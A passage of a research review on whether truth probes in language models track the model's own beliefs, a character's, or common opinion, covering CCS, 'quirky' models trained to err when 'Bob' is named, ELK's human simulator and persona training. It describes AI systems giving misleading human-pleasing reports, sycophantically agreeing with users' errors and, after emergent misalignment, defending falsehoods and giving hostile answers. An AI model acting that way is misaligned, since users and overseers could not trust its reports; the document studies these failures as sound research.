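Farquhar and colleagues also expected a model to represent the beliefs of many agents, not all of them human. A reasoner often has to imagine what would follow if it were wrong about something. To do this, a capable model might represent an agent just like itself except for one mistaken belief, which could be the one a researcher wants to check. Testing a probe on other questions couldn't distinguish that agent's beliefs from the model's.

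The highest estimate is in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, where Roger put the need at 20 bits or more. Choosing one of Roger's 20 orthogonal directions would take only 4.3 bits, because 2 to the power of 4.3 is about 20. But combinations of these directions often worked as well as the directions themselves. If each one can be either in or out of the combination, there are 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million. (Roger had tested the combinations with an older version of the code and did not publish those results.)

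| Estimate | Bits | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Burns, usual case | 1 to 3 | 2 to 8 |
| Burns, still manageable | 10 | 1,024 |
| Huben, "hundreds" | about 7 to 10 | 100 to 999 |
| Roger, single directions | 4.3 | 20 |
| Roger, combinations | 20 | 1,048,576 |

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. A million directions that all give the same verdicts represent one believer, and no further information is needed to choose among them. Roger's figure therefore doesn't estimate how many people's opinions a model represents. Burns was counting features that a model represents on nearly every prompt, while Huben was thinking of all the speakers that a model could represent on some prompt, so both could be right. In the Alice experiments, a single sentence about her added a candidate, which suggests that the number of candidates depends heavily on the text.

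Even with Huben's hundreds of believers, picking out the model's beliefs would take no more than the ten bits that Burns was prepared to accept. The disagreement is about whether those bits are available. To rule out half of the candidates, a researcher needs a question on which that half disagrees with the rest and on which the model's own belief is already known. It is hard to see where the first such question would come from.

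Errors in the probe make this worse, as Huben noted. CCS was wrong on about 29% of questions. Suppose a probe tracks candidate A but makes random errors at this rate, and A disagrees with candidate B on only five questions out of a hundred. Only those five can distinguish the candidates, and the probe has about an 85% chance of agreeing with A on at least three of them, so the researcher would pick B in about one case in seven. With hundreds of candidates, there would probably be many pairs this close.

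But there is little direct evidence that a model represents the beliefs of many different characters. Farquhar and the others looked for a more natural case than Alice, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They hoped that CCS would find the beliefs of someone with that stance, but they got many inconsistent and inaccurate probes. Most of the researchers still put the probability that their hypothesis was right at 90% or more, and one put it at 75%. Those figures seem rather high after a failed test, although the test was too messy for its failure to count for much.

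### Bob gets it wrong

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from models that researchers trained to make mistakes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight open models separately on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained each one to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of error when the name was "Bob".

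In the arithmetic set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high:

| Statement | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 23 + 41 = 64 | true | false |
| 23 + 41 = 74 | false | true |
| 23 + 41 = 65 | false | false |

Bob has a different rule in each set. He calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words, and he assumes the largest city in a region is its capital.

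Mallen and colleagues then trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name. In those prompts the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either one. In prompts with Bob's name, the two can differ. The researchers tested the probes on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. A score of 1 means the probe ranks the statements as Alice would, and 0 means it ranks them as Bob would.

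In the middle layers the probes usually still gave the correct answer, even though the model was about to give Bob's. In later layers some of them switched to Bob's answer. This makes sense if the model first works out whether the sum is right and only later prepares what to write. The choice of layer therefore matters a great deal, and a researcher who doesn't know about Bob has to choose without seeing his prompts. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe achieves 95% of the best above-chance performance on Alice's prompts. If the best score is 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance, they take the first layer that reaches 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88.

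To summarise the results they asked how much of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's a probe recovers:

(probe's score − Bob's score) / (Alice's score − Bob's score)

The scores here measure how well correct statements rank above incorrect ones. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's score and Alice's. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probe on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. On those hardest questions, Bob scored 0.53, hardly above chance, and Alice scored 0.87. The probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

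This supports the view that a model can have knowledge that doesn't depend on context. If the model had represented only the answer expected from whoever was speaking, a probe trained on Alice would have agreed with Bob on Bob's prompts. Instead, the correct answer was available in both contexts, in nearly the same form. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts scored 0.862, against 0.867 on Alice's. The result isn't guaranteed for every model, since the probe in Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals did follow the prescribed false answer. But it shows that a character can influence what a model writes without changing everything the model represents.

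Methods that don't use labels did much worse when Mallen and colleagues trained them as their inventors intended, on all the questions together, Alice's and Bob's, easy and hard. CCS recovered 15% of the gap this way, compared with 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions. Principal component analysis fell from 54% to 36%. These methods therefore did best on data that somebody had already selected as trustworthy, which removes most of the reason for using them. Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in their Alice experiments, where mixing in a second opinion also misled the methods.

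### What the quirky models leave open

Alice is a character too, and in the quirky models she is always right. A probe that returns the correct answer on Bob's prompts may be reading what the model believes or what Alice would say. Training encouraged the model to represent both characters' answers. One could test which it is reading by adding questions that Alice also gets wrong and checking whether the probe still finds the correct answer.

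A second experiment in the same paper strengthens this worry. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts and tested them on Alice's prompts. These probes didn't switch to the model's output either, which suggests that Bob's answer, or the cue it depends on, remained readable when Alice was speaking. If so, Bob's errors are also available in every context, so such availability isn't enough to make something the model's belief. The researchers singled out the correct answer as knowledge by choosing to train the first probes on Alice.

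The prompts also differ in how they use Bob. The arithmetic prompts end with "Bob:", so the model answers as Bob, which makes him a persona. Others ask a question such as "Does Bob think that Lima is in the Northern hemisphere?" A model that gives Bob's wrong answer to this question is correct, because the question is about what Bob thinks. A probe that returns the correct hemisphere on such a prompt tracks Lima's actual location rather than Bob's belief about it. That is useful in a lie detector, but some of the supposedly untruthful answers were true reports of a character's opinion.

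The models had also learned a great deal about arithmetic and geography before anyone introduced Bob, and the extra training changed most of the models only slightly, so Bob's rule may be a late addition that leaves the earlier calculation intact. A mistaken belief learned from millions of pages, such as a popular misconception, could be much more deeply mixed with the rest of what a model represents. Mallen and colleagues tested part of this by letting the training change all of a model's weights. The best method then recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the lighter training on the same models, so the result doesn't depend on the changes being small. It may still depend on Bob's errors being simple and being marked by a single name.

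Some methods did worse when the prompts were more varied. In Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt format and none of it with a mixture of ten or more, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back to 52%. This may work because the question makes the model judge the statement, regardless of who is speaking.

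### Separate selectors for a character and for reality

Farquhar and colleagues thought it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from their knowledge of other agents. If models do, a probe could look for that difference instead of consistency. Steele and colleagues found something roughly similar, in that a model selects between Anna's view of the cup's colour and the real colour in a step separate from where it stores the colour.

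To study how a model selects between a character's belief and reality, researchers copied a small part of the activations at the end of one question into another question, about Anna's cup, where the object and colour were different. If the copied part had contained a colour, that colour would have appeared in the answer, but it never did. Copying from a text about someone's belief made the model answer with the colour Anna believed her cup to be, and copying from a text about reality made it answer with the cup's real colour. Both effects occurred in every case, in three families of models.

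The two selectors are nearly orthogonal, which would mean little by itself, but they also have different effects. Using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the normal effect. When the researchers removed the belief selector from OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy about Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero. Removing the reality selector reduced its accuracy about the real colour from 100% to 2%. When the question was just "The cup is", with no mention of anyone, the models gave the real colour at least three quarters of the time.

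A probe could easily miss this arrangement. In one model, Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the activation at the colour word, and it identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the part of that activation that controlled the answer was the same in both cases, so a researcher with only the probe's score would have looked for the distinction in the wrong place.

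These selectors distinguish a character's view from reality, which is not quite the same as distinguishing it from the model's own view. The cup's real colour is whatever the narrator says it is, so the second selector may pick out the narrator's view rather than the model's. Because cups can be any colour, the model has no opinion of its own for the narrator to contradict. A better test would use a narrator who states something the model has reason to reject, such as "Anna believes that Paris is in France; in reality it is in Spain."

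## Can a probe tell what is true from what most people think?

A researcher can check whether a probe returns Alice's opinions by testing it on something Alice gets wrong. Common opinion is harder to rule out. To train or test a probe, researchers need statements they can label correctly. They can only be sure of a label when the matter is settled, which in practice means that informed people agree about it. Labeling those statements by what is true therefore gives the same labels as labeling them by what informed people think.

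Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, set out how much this leaves open. (The same pair later wrote *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.) They exclude statements such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices", because nobody can label these beyond dispute. They then list eleven properties other than truth that a probe could read while still doing well on the statements that remain. Some of these properties are stricter than truth and others are looser, so each calls for a different test:

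| Property the probe may read | Where it differs from truth | Can a researcher label such a case? |
|---|---|---|
| True and commonly believed | Truths that few people believe | Yes: "Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the Sun" |
| True or believed by most Westerners | Falsehoods that most Westerners believe | Yes: "Human beings have exactly five senses" |
| True and easily verifiable online | Truths that nobody can look up | Hardly ever |
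| Accepted by the scientific community | Matters on which scientists are wrong | Not while they are still wrong |

Researchers can therefore separate truth from public opinion, at least where experts have corrected the public. To separate it from expert opinion, they would need to know of a mistake that today's experts make. Adding popular misconceptions to the training data helps separate truth from public opinion but not from expert opinion, because experts supply the labels. A probe that reads expert opinion would be good enough for many purposes, but it couldn't reveal facts that a model represents but people don't know.

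Mistakes in the labels make a probe even more likely to learn common opinion instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found the misconception that humans have five senses in a widely used set of scientific facts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training statements are misconceptions that the labellers share, and common opinion is right about the rest. A perfect truth probe would match 990 labels and a perfect probe for common opinion would match all 1,000, so training would favour the probe for common opinion.

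### What the negation test shows

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had collected the set of facts, which contains 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and science. They trained small neural networks as probes on five of these subjects, and the probes did fairly well when tested on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for three late layers of a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

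| Test statements | Negated sentences in the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Almost none | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Almost none | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | 550, about companies | 53–60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would misclassify the negation of every statement it had classified correctly, and would score about 18%. The first result on negated facts lies between these figures, so the probes responded to "not", but far too weakly. The extra training brought them only slightly above chance, even though it also included the original version of every test statement.

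Nearly all the training labels were correct, but the probes still learned some other property that correlated with the labels. This failure was specific to these probes and their training data, since later probes have mostly handled negation.

The test does little to separate truth from common opinion, though. Almost everyone who thinks that the Earth orbits the Sun would also reject the claim that it doesn't. A probe for common opinion would therefore have passed, so these probes had probably not found common opinion either. A later probe that passes may still be detecting common opinion rather than truth.

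### Truth as what the text mostly says

There is reason to expect a model's representations of truth and common opinion to be similar. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes the truth that models encode as consistency with most examples in the training data. It suggests that models learn to represent this because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

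They tested this in an artificial world. Each training text makes two claims, for example about the capital of France and about Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both claims are correct, and otherwise both are filled in at random. A model that detects an error in the first claim can stop expecting the second to be right. With very many possible answers, this saves an average of

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

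bits when the model predicts the second answer. The saving is 1 bit if half of the texts are correct and 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, small models trained on such texts came to separate true from false claims along a direction.

The evidence from real text is more indirect. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked every event as having happened or not. Pairs of events from the same article that were both marked as not having happened were about twice as common as chance would predict. But an article can correctly report that a strike did not take place, so this may not show that falsehoods cluster.

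In the artificial world, the correct answer is the one that the texts give most often. If most of them said that humans have five senses, that would count as true. Real text also offers clues about which writers are reliable, but these clues may not help with this misconception, since "five senses" appears in schoolbooks next to many true statements. The claim that the Earth is flat usually appears in less reliable texts. A model that learned truth from such clues would probably end up with something close to the opinion of generally reliable writers.

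Researchers can change what a probe classifies as true by changing the text a model is trained on. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on documents asserting a false claim, truth probes mostly classified that claim as true. This result would fit either the model having come to believe the claim or the probes tracking whatever the training documents assert.

### The human simulator

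The worry that a system will report human opinion instead of its own knowledge is older than CCS. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

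People train the reporter on simple scenarios, where they can see for themselves what happened. At least two kinds of reporter could answer every question about these scenarios correctly. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about where the diamond is into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

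Suppose a robber steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict that picture, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

The direct translator never fits the training data better than the human simulator does. If the people who label the scenarios make a single mistake, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem remains even if every label is correct. It also remains if better-informed people label harder scenarios, since a simulator of those people would fit their labels too.

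A linear probe is much simpler than this reporter. It only multiplies and adds, so it can't compute what a person would conclude, and can return a human opinion only if the model has already computed one. A system trained to predict video might not need to compute human opinions, but doing so helps a language model predict what people write. A language model may therefore already represent the human simulator's answers as a direction in its activations.

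### Questions that nobody can answer

Burns recognised this problem in 2022 and guessed that the models of the time might represent only "what a human would say is true". If so, CCS could not have found anything else in them. Burns expected more capable models to represent their own view as well, and proposed a way to tell the two apart.

Suppose a researcher has found one feature for human opinion and one for the model's belief, but doesn't know which is which. The researcher could tell them apart using questions that the model can answer and no human can. A person would have to say "I don't know", so the feature for human opinion should output about 0.5, while the feature for the model's belief should output a value near 0 or 1. Nobody needs to know the right answers to run this test.

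Christiano and colleagues' robbery shows how the test can fail. No human can tell from the video where the diamond is, but the people watching don't feel unsure. They are confident that it is on the pedestal. With made-up outputs for three kinds of question:

| Kind of question | What a human would say | The model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| People know the answer | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| People know that they don't know | 0.50 | 0.98 |
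| People are confident and wrong | 0.97 | 0.02 |

In the last row both features are confident and they disagree, and nothing in the numbers shows which of them is the model's belief.

The test can still work if researchers choose questions from the middle row, and they can find such questions by asking people. For example, few people could say at a glance whether a claimed product of two twelve-digit numbers is right. But a test with these questions would identify the model's belief only for arithmetic. Truth directions often change with the subject, so researchers would have to assume that the same feature also holds the model's belief about diamonds and cameras.

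Treating a probe's confidence as the model's confidence is also risky. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the confidence term in CCS rewards outputs near 0 or 1, so training pushes the probe toward them even when the model is uncertain.

They compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't his beliefs, and he doesn't act on them. (This is partly why Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed criteria for belief that include how the model uses a representation.)

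Probes trained with labels have a related fault. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a probe with only two classes may confidently classify statements as true or false even when the model can neither confirm nor reject them, such as contested claims or claims about things absent from the model's training data. A probe for human opinion could therefore give a confident output on a question that leaves people completely unsure. Burns's test requires an output of 0.5 on such a question, so it would need a probe that can register "neither".

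### When a majority contradicts itself

Logic can sometimes distinguish common opinion from the belief of a single thinker. Suppose three villagers disagree about a well. Let A be "The well is clean" and B be "The well is deep".

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Caro | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each villager is consistent, but the majority accepts A, accepts B and rejects "A and B". The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made this problem of combining judgements well known. A probe for the majority's verdict would satisfy CCS, because a majority that accepts A also rejects "not A". But it would break the further rule that anyone who accepts two statements must also accept them joined by "and".

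This works only if the feature records the majority's verdict. If it records the share of people who agree, its outputs are 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for both. These are perfectly good probabilities. The rules require the probability of "A and B" to be at least

P(A) + P(B) − 1 = 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3

which it is. In general, an average of coherent opinions is itself coherent, so no rule of probability will expose a feature of this kind.

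For the same reason, a researcher can't count every output above 0.5 as a yes. One person who is unsure about the well could consistently hold these three probabilities. The contradiction is informative only when the outputs are close to certain. If a probe gives 0.95 to A and 0.95 to B, coherence requires at least 0.90 for both together, so an output near zero would violate it.

The statements must also divide people. If 95% of people accept A and 95% accept B, then at least 90% accept both, so the majority opinion is consistent. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that truth probes trained on simple statements carry over to sentences built with "and" and "or", but a probe for majority opinion would also carry over if most people accept the simple statements. One advantage of the test is that it needs no labels, so researchers can use the contested claims they normally have to leave out.

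No test of consistency, including this one, can rule out a single coherent speaker such as Ana. So this test won't detect common opinion if a model represents it by simulating a typical person, which seems more likely than tallying how many people believe each claim.

### Misconceptions and users' opinions

That leaves experiments on statements where opinion and truth differ. The best-known collection is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions according to *HalluLens* (2025). Larger models tended to give less truthful answers in the original tests, but later models do better on such material. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that language models accepted fewer of 50 popular myths than people do. Researchers could therefore test probes on questions where these models' answers are known to differ from common opinion, though the answers still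 agree with the psychologists who identified the myths.

Much recent work on probes concerns what the user thinks rather than what most people think. The two can coincide, as when a user repeats the common misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a plain "I believe the right answer is..." made models from all seven families it tested more likely to agree with the user.

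Models can also register a user's opinion without adopting it. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, asked three models about climate change, vaccines and evolution, with the user sounding either neutral or strongly sceptical. A probe could tell the two apart perfectly in Llama and Qwen, and with 72% accuracy in Mistral. Llama responded to scepticism about the climate by asserting the scientific consensus about three times as strongly, by a count of its wording. So the user's view was readable in a model that was arguing against it. (The probe may only have detected sceptical words, since the two versions of each prompt differed in wording.)

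It is less clear whether a model represents agreeing with someone's opinion the same way as agreeing with a factual error. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found that the direction for agreeing with claims that have no settled answer was nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness, with a cosine similarity below 0.14 in all five models tested. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained a probe to detect when a model gave in to a user on a matter of fact, then tested it on matters of opinion. It scored 0.91 in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama (chance is 0.5), so a finding about opinions in one model may not hold in another.

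Both studies look at whether the model agrees with someone, which differs from representing what that person thinks. A user's expectations can mislead a probe in a similar way. Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that true statements went against the user's expectations and false ones met them. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored only about 0.55 at separating true statements from false ones.

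von Klinski and colleagues built three further sets of this kind. In one, worked examples that reward wrong answers make the wrong answer more likely. In another, the correct answer to "What is 7 + 6?" breaks an instruction about brackets, while the wrong answer follows it. The third gives a character a private false belief about a sum. Each of the eight earlier probes failed on at least one set. A new probe, trained on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. But hardly anyone thinks that 7 + 6 is 11, so passing doesn't show that a probe can separate truth from common opinion.

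A comparison between models suggests how to test for that. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations or another model's. Over all the questions, the other model's activations usually did about as well, because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. This agreement hid a difference on facts. On questions where only one of the two models was right, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

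Truth and common opinion probably agree on far more than 80% of the statements in a typical training set. If they differ on 2%, a perfect probe for common opinion still scores 98% when graded on truth, so the overall score is almost useless for telling the two kinds of probe apart. Researchers should report the score on popular misconceptions separately. In a related comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction for what people believed in past eras was nearly orthogonal to the study's truth direction.

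Ashuach and colleagues add a useful precaution: test on the disagreements, but don't train on them alone. A probe trained only on misconceptions could score perfectly by reading common opinion and reversing it. Training on settled facts and testing on misconceptions avoids this. A probe that did well on that test would not be reading public opinion, though it might still be reading the opinion of the experts who wrote the labels.

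## What happens to a model's representation of truth when it plays a role?

Past errors help separate truth from opinion, because a whole era can be confidently wrong about something that anyone can now look up. They also allow a harder test than the quirky models did, where Bob was only a name attached to one simple kind of mistake. A language model's training data includes a great deal about Charles Darwin, who held many beliefs, some of which turned out to be false. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model that speaks as such a person also represents his false beliefs as true.

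### Darwin and the aether

They used 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Herodotus, Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, another model wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. Sturgeon and colleagues illustrate the four main ones with Darwin:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
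|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between the two statements in the first row. Both are false, so a probe for modern truth should treat them alike whether or not the model is playing Darwin. A probe for the speaker's opinion should separate them once the role begins.

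The researchers put Llama 3.3 70B into each role in four ways:

- a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that told the model who it was
- up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, which never gave the name
- fine-tuning, or further training, on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, a heavier procedure designed to instil a character.

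The system prompt and the fine-tuning both made the model identify itself as the character almost every time. The biographies did so about half the time, nearly always for famous people and never for some obscure ones. The results for biographies therefore average over cases where the model identified itself as the character and cases where it didn't.

For comparison, the study included models with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour after narrow training that Jan Betley and others reported in 2025. The comparison models were trained on bad medical advice, and they also gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to medicine.

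The researchers measured the internal change with a truth probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements. The probe's raw scores have no natural unit, so they rescaled them to make 0 the average score of ordinary false statements and 1 the average score of ordinary true ones. If those averages were −3 and 2, a raw score of −2 would become (−2 + 3) / 5 = 0.2. A false claim that moves from 0 to 0.2 has moved a fifth of the way from the false average to the true one.

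Two tests of behaviour accompanied the probe. In the first, the researchers put a false claim into the model's mouth, and a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They counted how often the model stood by the claim. In the second, the user asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim, and they counted how often the model reasoned as if the claim were true. These are the main results for Llama:

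| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary role-play is the shallowest of the three. A model fine-tuned to play Darwin will say that the aether exists, but the probe still classifies the claim as false, and the model usually retracts it when somebody objects.

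Whether misalignment shifts the probe more than character training depends on which statements one counts. The researchers tested the misaligned model on thirteen categories of statement, but the +0.28 in the first column is the average for only the two that moved most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The average over all thirteen is about +0.11, and the behavioural percentages in that row also cover all thirteen. The first-column figure for character training comes from layer 30, while the misalignment figure comes from layer 56. At layer 56, the figure for character training is +0.201.

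The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between role-play and misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to be Ada Lovelace with the same settings and the same number of examples, 7,049, as a misaligned one. The Lovelace model defended 3.3% of its false claims and the misaligned model 45.8%, and the shifts were +0.17 and +0.44. (The main analysis gave +0.28 after the same amount of misaligned training, so none of these shifts is very precise.)

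### When Darwin backs down

In a sample conversation, the fine-tuned Darwin first says the aether fills all of space. When the user objects, he admits he is no physicist and should not have sounded so certain. Sturgeon and colleagues treat such retractions as a sign of weak commitment.

But the real Darwin might well have said the same. The instructions described the character as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so the model could have backed down because it was playing him well. A model that had fully adopted Darwin's beliefs, along with his manners, might also fail this test.

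Modesty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The fine-tuned personas defended 64.9% of the statements that were accepted in their time and are still true, but 14.2% of those that were accepted then and are now known to be false. A modest character should back down about equally often on both. Something other than the character's opinion affects which claims the model defends, probably whether those claims are true by modern knowledge.

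The probe also partly predicts which false claims a persona will defend. The defence rate was about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average probe score and 27% for claims one standard deviation above it. The relationship held when the researchers replaced each claim's score with how much the training had changed that score. This suggests that the relationship doesn't exist only because some errors are more plausible, which would raise both the score and the defence rate. The correlation is weak (0.21 for the scores and 0.15 for the changes), but the two measurements could easily have been unrelated.

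### The errors a persona shares

If role-play changed only what the model says, the two kinds of false statement should move together inside it. They don't. This table gives the average change in the raw probe score at layer 30:

| Statements | With the system prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in every era | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| True today, persona would accept | −1.61 | −1.00 |
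| False today, persona would reject | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| False today, persona would accept | −0.91 | −0.07 |

Every category falls, including facts that nobody has ever disputed, so a lower score here can't mean that the model has stopped believing the statement. Only the differences between rows are informative. Sturgeon and colleagues subtract the change for errors that the persona would reject from the change for errors the persona shares, and call the result the protection gap. With the system prompt it is

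−0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97

and after fine-tuning it is −0.07 − (−1.67) = 1.60. At layer 56 the gaps are 0.86 and 0.93, and both are positive for all 15 personas. (Layer 56 deserves more trust. The researchers trained the probe on plain text, and when they presented ordinary facts in chat format it still separated true from false well at layer 56, but was no better than chance between layers 24 and 30.)

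This complicates the conclusion that role-play is shallow. The shared errors remain on the false side, but the role very consistently makes them look less false than other errors on the same topics.

The probe may respond partly to how likely a sentence is, as the researchers admit. Sentences about the aether are rare outside nineteenth-century texts, so a Victorian setting makes them much more likely. Sentences about natural selection are common in modern texts and gain little from the setting. If the probe does respond to likelihood, the old errors would fall least. This fits the results better than the explanation that the model partly takes on the persona's beliefs, because Darwin would also accept the statements in the second row of the table, and those fell further than the errors he shares.

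Control experiments support the idea that the setting accounts for some of the effect. On Llama, the gap at layer 30 was 0.88 with 32 biographical facts about the right person, 0.67 with facts about the other personas, and about 0.35 with neutral facts about things like Antarctica. So perhaps three quarters of the effect doesn't depend on who the person is. On a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, facts about the right person gave a gap of 1.18, while every control gave a gap below zero. According to the post that accompanies the paper, the controls do not reproduce the effect, which is right for Qwen but only partly right for Llama.

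The post also reports that the gap is not just the truth probe detecting what the persona would say. The paper supports this with a second probe, trained to tell the errors a persona shares from the errors it rejects. This probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, closer to zero than is typical for two random directions. An angle alone is weak evidence, but the truth probe's scores also support this. Before any role-play, they averaged −1.10 for the shared errors and −0.97 for the rejected ones, so the truth probe hardly distinguished them.

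That shows that endorsement and truth are separate in the neutral model, but not that they stay separate after training changes the model. When the researchers removed the endorsement direction, which represents what the persona would say, from the activations of the character-trained models, 61% of the gap remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen. Most of the shift therefore lies outside that direction, though a good part of it lies along it in Llama.

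Someone who really shared Darwin's view of the world would also doubt that continents drift. Prompts, biographies and ordinary fine-tuning produced no significant sign of such doubt, since truths the persona would reject fell no further than truths it would accept. Only the heavier character training lowered the truths the persona would reject, and Llama trained that way also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. A lighter role seems to add some tolerance for old errors without removing any modern knowledge, as one would expect of an actor.

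### Which probe should one trust?

To compare a model before and after training, a researcher needs a probe that works on both versions. Ordinary persona fine-tuning changes the truth direction only slightly, since a new truth probe trained on the fine-tuned model at layer 30 has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original. After the misaligned training, the similarity is 0.58 in Llama (a turn of about 55 degrees), 0.49 in Qwen 3 8B and 0.35 in Qwen 2.5 14B.

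The researcher can now fit a new probe to the changed model or keep using the old one. Fitting a new probe relies on the principle of charity, because it assumes that the misaligned model still believes the truth about cities and Spanish words. That seems reasonable here, but the experiment can't also test it. Keeping the old probe avoids that assumption but requires another, that the old direction still represents truth even though training has clearly changed something in the model.

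Sturgeon and colleagues used new probes for their main results and then repeated the measurement with the original probe and its original scale. For statements denying historical atrocities, the shifts were:

| Model | New probe | Original probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.41 | +0.53 |
| Qwen 3 8B | +0.16 | +0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.29 | +0.48 |

The shift is positive with both the original and the new probes, so the new probes didn't create it. But its size is uncertain. Qwen 3 moved about half as far as Llama with the new probes and slightly further with the original ones.

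This choice can matter a lot after character training, which turned Llama's truth direction even further, to an average cosine similarity of 0.40. At layer 56, the gap between the errors a persona shares and other errors was +0.201 with new probes and +0.04 with the original probe. When the researchers kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 points of its scale using the trained model's own scores for true and false statements, the gap was +0.39. The largest gap is nearly ten times the smallest, although the model and the statements were the same each time.

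All three answers are positive, so whichever one we use, we can conclude that character training made the shared errors look less false. The other half of the result, that modern truths came to look less true, appears in Llama with the new probes but not with the original one, so without other evidence the conclusion depends on the choice of probe. The model also denies modern truths more readily, which is some further evidence, though a model can deny something it represents as true.

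### Does a misaligned model believe what it says?

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment gives a model a different worldview, whereas fine-tuning on a persona selects a character the model already contains. The first claim is harder to support than the second.

The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including plain factual ones, even though the misaligned Llama's probe scores for false statements such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany" shifted by only 0.01. The defence rate in a category also didn't reliably follow the shift in its probe scores, as we would expect if defending a claim showed belief. The researchers describe this as general rigidity, but the misaligned Llama wasn't equally stubborn about everything. It defended 56% of its false claims and only 35% of the true statements it had made. Training on confident bad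 advice may have taught the model to defend falsehoods without teaching it to believe them.

The challenge test also starts from a claim the researchers supplied. It measures what a model does after asserting something. When it generated its own answers, this Llama model gave misaligned ones to only about 6% of open-ended questions.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence against the worldview account in *Knowingly Wrong*. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, none with harmful content. The more obviously wrong the training answers were, the more misaligned the model became on unrelated questions. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned responses rose from 4% to over 60%.

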